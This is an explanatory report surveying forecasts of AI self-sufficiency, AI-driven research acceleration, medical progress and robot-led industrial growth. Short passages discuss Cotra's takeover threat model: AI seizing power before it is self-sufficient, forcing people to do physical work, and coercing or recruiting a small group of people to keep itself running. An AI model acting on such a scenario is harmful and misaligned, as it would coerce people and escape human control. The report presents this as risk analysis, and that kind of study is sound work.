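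Small trials can give some indication. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave AI agents two large software projects and an hour or two of written guidance, and they completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. He had to remind them of their priorities and prod them to continue. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on minor adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

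In software, agents can often write their own tests and use them to correct mistakes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. AI research has fewer easy checks of this kind, and an agent that can't tell whether it is making progress may work indefinitely and achieve nothing.

A company could test this more directly by giving agents a research question and a fixed allowance of chips, then keeping people out for a month. If useful results stopped after the first week, the agents had probably been relying on plans people left them. Holidays and AI outages provide cruder evidence, and are usually too short to be conclusive. The work that continues while staff are away gives some indication of how much would be lost by removing humans, and the work that continues during an outage gives some indication of how much would be lost by removing the AI systems.

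### An AI population that could outlive us

Cotra had proposed a single milestone in January 2026, in *Self-sufficient AI*. AI is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, the AI systems and the machinery they control could keep making more copies of themselves until they reached hard physical limits. At first they might do this by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and find new sources of power. Throughout, they would have to repair whatever broke, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

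This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI with the skill to run a power station still couldn't run one if people hadn't installed the robots it needed. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence, however, that regulation, habit and physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself. AI companies could also take over slower suppliers' work, though that seems more plausible for chip design than for mining.

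Self-sufficiency requires more than production adequacy. Suppose an AI population runs on 10 million chips, a fifth of them fail each year, and the industry makes 20 million a year with human help. Without humans, the industry must make more than 2 million a year for the population to grow, so its output can fall by just under 90%. If output fell by 95%, production would still count as adequate, but the AI population would shrink. Continued growth would also require new science, and therefore at least adequacy in research. Cotra puts production supremacy well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient, so self-sufficiency falls between production adequacy and production supremacy.

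It is less clear whether AI self-sufficiency comes before or after production parity. In January Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She has since described this as a 50% forecast for ten years, which suggests a median around 2036, about four years after her median for production parity. The two medians are consistent if AI becomes more important than people to production long before it can do without them. She may also have shortened her forecasts between the two posts.

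The milestone matters to Cotra because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But they could seize power before then and force people to do the remaining physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra holds to "more likely than not within 10 years". Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives a median of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

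Lee draws on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he watched delivery robots made by Starship carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He suspects repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but the company will still need years to replace most taxis.

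Lee thinks humanoid robots are further behind. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with comparable abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines.

Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that the main reason these robots are not very useful is their poor "brains". If that is right, better AI could suddenly make existing designs useful. She asked whether it would then be reasonable to extrapolate a yearly doubling in production. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production starts growing rapidly, but said that nobody can predict when a robot will become durable enough to be worth buying.

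The number of robots depends heavily on how fast production grows. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made a total of about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* extrapolates recent trends to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which requires much faster growth, but it calls the extrapolation naive. Durability matters as much as growth. Keeping 10 million robots working would take 520 million repairs a year if each broke down weekly, as in one of Lee's examples, but only a million replacements a year if each lasted ten years.

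They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI on much of this work before then, since automating it is profitable, and that future AI may be able to work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee wasn't sure that automating the work would be so profitable. He suspected that chip factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people for the unexpected faults.

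Clara Collier, who moderated, pressed Cotra on all the tasks further up the supply chain, which companies have less reason to train AI to do individually. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle them, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time from broad training. The comparison is reasonable, but language models had an enormous stock of human writing to learn from, and robots have no similar data for touch. Collier noted the argument that the sensors needed to collect it don't exist yet.

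In his most serious objection, Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Under Cotra's definitions, such a sector could fall short of adequacy for decades. If a mine can't run without someone to clear jams, removing the humans would cut its output by 100%, however little of the work they do. Once robots could clear jams too, the loss might drop from 100% to almost nothing, and adequacy, parity and perhaps supremacy could arrive close together. The long wait would then come before production adequacy, which Cotra places soon after research supremacy.

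Cotra also considers a possible route other than robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She is reluctant to give it a very low probability. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

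Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots over the next few years, and Lee would especially watch their cost and how easily people can repair them. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were still few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will keep an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation that takes over more of AI production, and she would also like a graph of how robot hands are improving.

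Cotra also proposed counting the people that AI still needs. She guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions. Lee thinks AI could run a society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he also expects this to take tens of millions. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. If the number fell that low, an AI would need to coerce or recruit only a small group to keep itself going.

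## Forecasts of faster research: MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Amodei

Forecasting when a cancer vaccine or a better battery will be invented requires estimating both when AI could replace researchers and how much sooner inventions arrive when there is more research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this speed-up for technology as a whole, using an equation from growth economics. Amodei estimates it for biology and medicine, relying largely on his experience as a biologist.

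MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by imagining that the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

### The growth of AI research effort

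MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to match what all AI systems contribute to research. In early 2025 they estimated its growth from two trends. AI companies were multiplying the chips available for running AI by about 2.5 each year. Better methods and larger training runs were cutting the computing needed to run AI of a given ability by a factor of about ten each year. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

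The tenfold figure has some direct support. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same number. The estimate leaves out the option of running fewer but smarter systems on the same chips, which might achieve more.

While AI contributes little to research, even very fast growth in its contribution barely changes total research effort. Once AI reaches parity, supplying as much effort as all human researchers, the total grows at nearly the same rate as AI effort. If AI effort grew fivefold in the year after parity, total effort would triple, from two units (one human and one AI) to six.

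In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year. They suppose that power shortages have stopped training runs from getting larger and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining feedback loop in its own software. Algorithms still improve by a factor of 2.5 each year and the chips for running AI double, so research effort rises about ten-million-fold over the decade. (They write ten billion at one point, but use ten million in their table and main calculation.) In the aggressive scenario, which includes the feedback loop, effort grows 25-fold each year.

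The conservative scenario may be too optimistic about algorithms. It assumes they improve 10,000-fold over the decade while training runs stay the same size. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that progress in algorithms keeps pace with training compute, and they expect only a 1,000-fold improvement in algorithms from a 10,000-fold increase in compute. If larger training runs help researchers find better algorithms, progress would slow when the runs stopped growing.

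### From effort to technological pace

More effort speeds up research less than proportionally, partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Economists represent this by making the pace of progress proportional to effort raised to a power below 1. A hundredfold increase in effort makes progress 10 times as fast if the exponent is 0.5 (100^0.5 = 10), and about 32 times as fast if it is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

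Ideas also get harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, according to estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, but technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The full equation includes both effects:

(dA/dt) / A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. Economists measure A by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, represents duplication, and β, set at 2.4, represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each time technology doubles, keeping up the same pace takes 2^(2.4/0.75) ≈ 9 times as much research effort.

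When effort grows by 4% a year, technology's annual growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25%. A century of ordinary progress therefore multiplies the level of technology, A, by about 3.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving this in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in effort, or about 1,000-fold if effort grew steadily.

The equation can also be solved exactly. If A and S both start at 1, then after T years

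A(T)^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × ∫ S^0.75 dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to T. This gives a higher requirement of about 2,700-fold, but the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of more than 3,000. The authors put the decade's progress in that scenario at more than 300 ordinary years. The exact solution gives about 280.

Most of that progress comes late in the decade. A technology that ordinary research would reach in 10 years arrives 2.2 years after parity, one that would take 50 years arrives after 4.1, and one that would take 100 years arrives after 5.5. Inventions that would otherwise come 50 years apart could arrive less than a year and a half apart, which leaves much less time to adjust to one before the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there may be a fixed lag of a few years before the extra effort leads to new technology, which would delay all these dates but not cancel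 the acceleration.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how many ordinary years of progress occur in a decade of the conservative scenario if one assumption changes. In the rows where λ changes, β changes too, so that the equation still fits the historical growth rate.

| Change to the conservative scenario | Ordinary years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| No duplication of work (λ = 1) | 310 |
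| More duplication (λ = 0.5) | 220 |
| Laboratories and equipment do not grow | 170 |
| Effort only doubles each year | 80 |
| Pace rises with the logarithm of effort | 70 |
| The same, but ideas also get harder to find | 35 |

The exponent for duplication matters surprisingly little. If it is lower, duplication explains more of the historical slowdown, so the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen more slowly than economists thought.

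The row about laboratories uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's method. They give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If companies kept adding chips but algorithms stopped improving, effort would double each year and the result would be 80 years, which most people would still call a transformation. If laboratories also stayed as they are, the result would fall to just under 50 years.

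The last two rows instead assume that the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. This might happen if researchers start with the tasks they can easily divide among themselves, so that extra researchers eventually have little left to do but wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who credit the point to the economist Phil Trammell, calculate that ten million times the effort would make progress about 13 times as fast. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this model. The case is weaker still because the ten-millionfold increase is reached only at the end of the decade, so the average speed-up over the ten years is about sevenfold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

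The shape of the curve matters more than the numbers in it, and we can infer little about the shape from history, because the data cover a 20-fold increase in researchers over 90 years, whereas the forecast concerns a ten-million-fold increase in ten years. Some large acceleration looks likely under every row of the table, but we can't establish from the equation that it would amount to a full century of progress.

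### Slow fields and slow steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and human trials would hold research back. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow AI down. One reason is that their claim is about average progress across fields, and mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

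Fast progress in some areas can make up for slow progress in others, but this works much better across fields than across steps within a project. Suppose a fifth of technological progress comes from fields that AI can't speed up at all. The other fields would then have to go about 12 times as fast for the average speedup to be tenfold. But if a fifth of the time spent on each project is waiting that can't be shortened, no project can go more than five times as fast. Fields also depend on each other, which an average doesn't capture, and a few slow sectors may limit what the whole economy can produce.

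MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to get more out of each experiment. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing an experiment and analysing its results. High profits would attract investment in more laboratories, where people would do the physical work at first and robots would do it later. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of how much experimental work computation can sometimes replace. They estimate that it produced in one year what would have taken experimenters 80. However, AlphaFold was trained on decades of experimental results, and experiments still provide details that matter for how drugs work.

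AI researchers as a group have been less confident that progress will be this fast. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years after human-level AI and an 80% chance after thirty. These answers are compatible with the estimate of a century's progress in a decade, since a decade falls between the two dates, but they do little to support it.

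### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and mRNA vaccines. He expects these discoveries to come ten times as fast with powerful AI, and he thinks most other progress would follow from them.

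His evidence is that a small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which points to skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were also often small and poorly funded.

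CRISPR is the best of this evidence because it suggests that researchers lacked an idea for much of that time. The pattern of repeated success is harder to interpret, since a scientist who makes one major discovery usually gets more money and better students for the next. Small projects that failed are also easy to forget, so the successful ones may lead us to overestimate how much ingenuity can achieve on its own.

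Besides slow experiments and missing data, Amodei names three limits on what intelligence can achieve. The first is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even huge computing power barely improves predictions. In biology, complexity is also part of the reason that clear data are scarce. The second is that laws and habits constrain people, as they have with nuclear power and supersonic flight. The third is the laws of physics, which are absolute.

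Because of these limits, Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but doubts that AI could achieve 100 years' worth in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment some minimum number of times, however many projects they run side by side. He also expects AI's ability to improve itself to matter less than others think, since the returns to extra intelligence would diminish. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, by contrast, the improvement of AI itself adds greatly to research effort, although the two forecast speeds are similar.

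His medical milestones are unusually specific:

| Milestone within 5 to 10 years | What might remain |
|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains |
| Cancer deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare and difficult cancers |
| Prevention and cure of most genetic disease | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
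| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | Damage that patients already have |
| Cures or very effective treatment for most mental illness | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain |
| Human lifespan doubled to about 150 | Proof that the treatment worked |

He also expects better treatment for diabetes, heart disease and autoimmune disease, along with much more control over weight, appearance and reproduction. He does not expect mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software, within the period. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the listed milestones between 2031 and 2036.

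Amodei says he used no rigorous method for the list, and it isn't simply an extension of existing trends by a century. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. The lifespan forecast relies on life expectancy having nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, so it is weak evidence about how fast researchers could slow ageing. He acknowledges the difference but thinks human science would probably have found some way to continue the trend.

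### The arithmetic of clinical trials

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the other four years of work ten times faster, the total is

6 + 4/10 = 6.4 years.

The drug arrives only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the research took no time at all, patients would wait six years.

This limits how quickly one drug can reach patients, but not how many drugs can be in development at once. If ten times as many candidates went through trials, drugs could reach patients at ten times the usual rate after the initial wait. Suppose one drug takes L years. For the first L years, patients receive only the drugs already in development, which bring L years of ordinary progress. After T years, if T is longer than L, patients have received L + 10 × (T − L) years of ordinary progress.

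| Trials and approval | Time for one drug | Progress reaching patients in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 7.9 years | 5 years' worth | 29 years' worth |
| 6 years | 6.4 years | 5 years' worth | 42 years' worth |
| 3 years | 3.4 years | 19 years' worth | 69 years' worth |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 37 years' worth | 87 years' worth |

In this calculation, trials and approval can take at most about five years if 50 years of progress are to fit into ten. Fitting them into five would require discovery to speed up more than tenfold, even if approval were instant. Amodei's range is therefore more plausible as a forecast of discoveries than of cures available to patients.

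The calculation optimistically assumes that one drug's design doesn't depend on another's trial. Amodei expects treatments to need "a few tries". Three attempts in a row would take about 19 years with six-year trials and about four years with one-year trials. The calculation also assumes that hospitals could find enough patients for ten times as many trials and that regulators could review them all.

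Amodei answers that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large studies to tell whether it helps. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many. Regulators also approve more effective drugs more readily. He cites the mRNA COVID vaccines, which took nine months and which he thinks should have taken about two. He treats about a year from start to finish as a realistic delay for drugs that work very well.

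COVID was close to the best case, though, because the disease was common enough for researchers to see within months whether vaccinated people caught it less often. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, they may have to wait years for enough people in the comparison group to become ill. A more effective drug reduces the number of people the trial needs but doesn't make the disease develop sooner in the comparison group.

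### Which delays could shrink

In January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay mainly about risks, so his forecast still starts from the same event. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if trends continued for only another year or two. He has also put more emphasis on regulation since making the forecast. He reported in the same essay that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Without reform, he expects AI to "jam or overload" the system with new candidates.

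The first row of the table corresponds to that delay, and the last to the one-year delay in his 2024 essay. The two essays are consistent, because the earlier one described drugs that work exceptionally well and the later one describes the typical case. But if the typical delay persists, patients would see 29 years' worth of progress in the first decade instead of 87. For patients to benefit as quickly as the compressed century forecasts, there would have to be regulatory reform, or most new drugs would have to be far better than today's.

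Amodei proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI methods in place of slow tests. Some of these methods would mainly save work before or during a trial. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, which would avoid tests on several animal species. It might also choose doses more accurately, so that researchers test fewer of them. Existing patient records could replace part of the comparison group, so a trial would need fewer volunteers.

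Trials could save more time by using surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as a change in the blood, that stand in for an outcome like death or dementia. A trial could then finish without waiting for the outcome itself. But a surrogate is useful only if changing it reliably changes the outcome, and proving that may require the long study it was meant to avoid. Large sets of old medical records could help show the link, but a new kind of drug might still improve the measurement without improving health.

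*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted slower progress than Amodei did, on the grounds that human failings and existing laws and institutions are more restrictive than he thought, but gave no alternative dates. Amodei had already conceded that regulations and misplaced fears limit many technologies, but he considered medicine a partial exception because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they are available. Approval would then be the main institutional delay, and governments could shorten it faster than they could change the habits of a whole industry.

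Ageing is the hardest case for these reforms. Showing that a treatment for ageing lengthens lives would take decades, so researchers need a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing. Amodei suggests that such a measure may be the most important thing missing. He also concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year window and only find out later.

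## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Unlike new drugs, houses, power stations and computers don't need long trials, so how soon people could have far more of them after transformative AI depends mostly on how quickly factories can produce more factories. A shortage of workers currently limits that growth, because a company that doubled its machines would have nobody to run half of them. If robots could do all the physical work, they could build more robots and factories, which would then build still more. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), call this process an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

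### Three stages

The explosion begins with human workers under AI direction. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI systems could watch them, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance would double what each worker produces, better management would triple what firms produce, and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. (Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down.)

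The tenfold estimate looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), later compared good and average factories in the United States. A factory at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects things like location and pricing. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials, which would take time to make.

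In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the network as a whole could reproduce itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because existing equipment is designed for human bodies, but specialised machines would probably replace them.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger objects (the next section discusses whether such machines are possible). Davidson and Hadshar put this stage last because they expect ordinary factories to reach a maximum speed, and smaller things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than animals, partly because they have more surface area per gram and so can absorb what they need sooner. Shrinking larger machines may also speed them up. An engineer who commented on Binder's work calculated that a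 machine shop at one fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, although some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up when it shrinks.

The first two stages come in that order because physical work is harder to automate. Data on it is scarce, and robots have to cope with friction and dropped parts, which software doesn't. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots after perfecting the design.

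Binder (2026) expects a shorter wait for capable robots, arguing in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some of those jobs already demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years. Amputees have farmed and welded with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. The hook example partly answers Lee's point about touch sensors, though a person with a hook can still feel with the rest of their body. If Binder is right, the stage of AI-directed human labour might last only as long as it takes to build enough robots.

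### The first doubling and those after it

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first automated factories would take to double the number of robots. One compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to a little under half the value of their physical capital, so they would have needed about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. This estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but automated factories could offset that by running day and night. AI management might also make them two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

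The other method treats a robot as an investment. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But manufacturers set today's robot prices expecting to spread the cost of a factory over many years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, manufacturers would need new factories almost immediately, and building them that quickly would be expensive. After allowing for these costs and for cheap AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year.

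They have less confidence in this method. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Later doublings should be faster because manufacturers learn from experience. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could make twice as many, so the growth rate would double. In the chemical, energy and electrical industries, production has had to double between one and ten times for costs to halve. The economy as a whole has needed about three doublings, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need one to five.

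Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate rises smoothly, doubling after every k doublings in the number of robots. A doubling that follows n earlier ones then takes 2^(−n/k) years. The table shows when the robots would start to double about once a month.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) | Doublings before the monthly pace | Increase in robots by then | Time since the start |
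|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16-fold | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 11 | about 2,000-fold | 4.5 years |
| 5 | 18 | about 260,000-fold | 7.1 years |

If the first doubling took three years, all the times in the last column would triple, and the robots would then be doubling about every three months.

No learning curve can continue like this forever. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as companies have made so far. By that point, the doubling time would be a few days at their slowest learning rate, a few hours at the middle rate, and less than a second at the fastest. The last figure is absurd, so costs must stop falling at that rate long before then. They base a more realistic limit on animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks.

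Learning curves may also overstate the early acceleration. Past industries usually expanded over decades, during which researchers elsewhere made discoveries that helped reduce costs. A factory that doubles its production within a year may not cut its costs as much as one that took ten years. And if even one essential kind of machine got cheaper more slowly than the robots, it would slow the growth of the rest of the industry.

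### The Von Neumann growth rate

Robots are only a small part of what an automated economy would have to reproduce. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tries to account for the rest using input-output tables. These are government statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. For 398 sectors of the American economy, Binder combines these tables with related statistics on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. He assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, but that each sector otherwise uses the methods of 2017.

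He then calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. It takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. The equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the output of every sector and g is the growth rate. The matrix A gives the inputs that production uses up, D the capital that wears out each year, and K the capital that each sector needs. On the left is everything the economy makes, and on the right is everything it must make to keep running and grow at the rate g. There is one highest value of g at which all the sectors can grow together, and one mix of sectors that achieves it.

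With a single sector, the equation becomes g = (1 − a − d)/k. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 5 cents of machinery and requires 90 cents of capital (invented figures). Then g = 0.45/0.90 = 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

For the real tables, Binder gets these results:

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
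|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as much as today | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computers at estimated cost | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with plants run as hard as in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with plants running nonstop | 0.95 | 9 months |

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference to how fast the economy could double. A $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder estimates that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking of about 130 workers. The number of workers is very uncertain because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes,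 the economy would double in just over two years at today's level of use.

Unlike MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, the growth of Binder's economy requires no inventions beyond those that automate the work. It comes from making more of what can already be made. The US economy grows much more slowly today because it consumes about four fifths of its output, and most of its investment replaces things that have worn out.

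### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and services to fit that description. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to shift production to the right mix.

He begins with a simple model in which investors put a fraction s of today's output, Y, into a separate automated sector each year. The sector also reinvests all of its own output, so its capital K grows according to

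dK/dt = gK + sY.

Outside investment matters most at first, but the sector's own growth soon matters more. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. A small group of determined investors could therefore start an industrial explosion without much support from others, as long as they could buy the machines they needed.

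Binder's fuller model follows 71 sectors and finds the fastest possible growth path that keeps everyone's consumption at its current level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the essential sectors because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses their output to measure the size of the economy. If plants run as hard as they would in an emergency and there are no construction delays, utility output reaches twice today's level after 2.4 years, four times after 3.8 years, and eight times after 4.9 years.

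Automated industry reproduces itself more slowly when people consume some of its output instead of investing it, and when new equipment takes time to start work. The table gives the number of years utilities take to double for different shares of output invested and different average delays.

| Share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
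| At most 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With 50% investment and a half-year delay, the next doubling takes only 2.3 years, because by then most of the economy has shifted towards making machines. If full automation happened in 2035, electricity output would double in 2039 and again in late 2041.

Tearing down old buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high recovery rate. People still need most of what exists, and materials from houses are not much use for building factories.

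The model projects more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI analysis, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply. The two projections are broadly similar, although Epoch AI's depends on aggressive assumptions.

Real investors would probably take longer than the model does, because the model assumes that every machine in the economy is put to its best possible use and that automation already works well at the start. But the first doubling could also be faster than in the model, because companies may have made many more robots and chips by the time full automation is possible, and technology would keep improving during the change. Binder doesn't estimate which of these errors is larger. Four or five years seems reasonable for the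 first doubling if governments and investors want it to happen quickly, but it is not a typical outcome across all possible futures.

### Doubling in four to eight months

Today's production methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and machines last for decades. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if it chose its methods again, using only current or past technology.

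The change he is most confident about is removing everything that serves human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, which factories without people don't need. Managing every plant as well as the best ones would also help a little.

Binder expects larger gains from building shorter-lived equipment. A machine that lasts thirty years makes sense when the interest rate is 5% a year. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, so it would be better to build a cheap machine now and replace it soon. An automated economy would also use more labour and less machinery, because labour would be cheaper. Binder estimates that robots and computers could do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

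For this reason, some old methods would be better than new ones. Since 1947, American industry has mostly progressed by replacing workers with machines, which increases output per worker but requires more capital per unit of output. According to Binder, the Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved over that time. His model can use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for up to 97 goods that are similar enough to compare.

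| Methods, with short construction delays | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 7 months |
| Old and new, only for the goods easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old and new, with all comparable goods and other improvements | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

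He concludes that the maximum rate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of the range seems better supported, because the higher rates require many uncertain improvements to work together. Estimates of the higher rates also depend on comparing goods by price across seventy years in which the goods changed.

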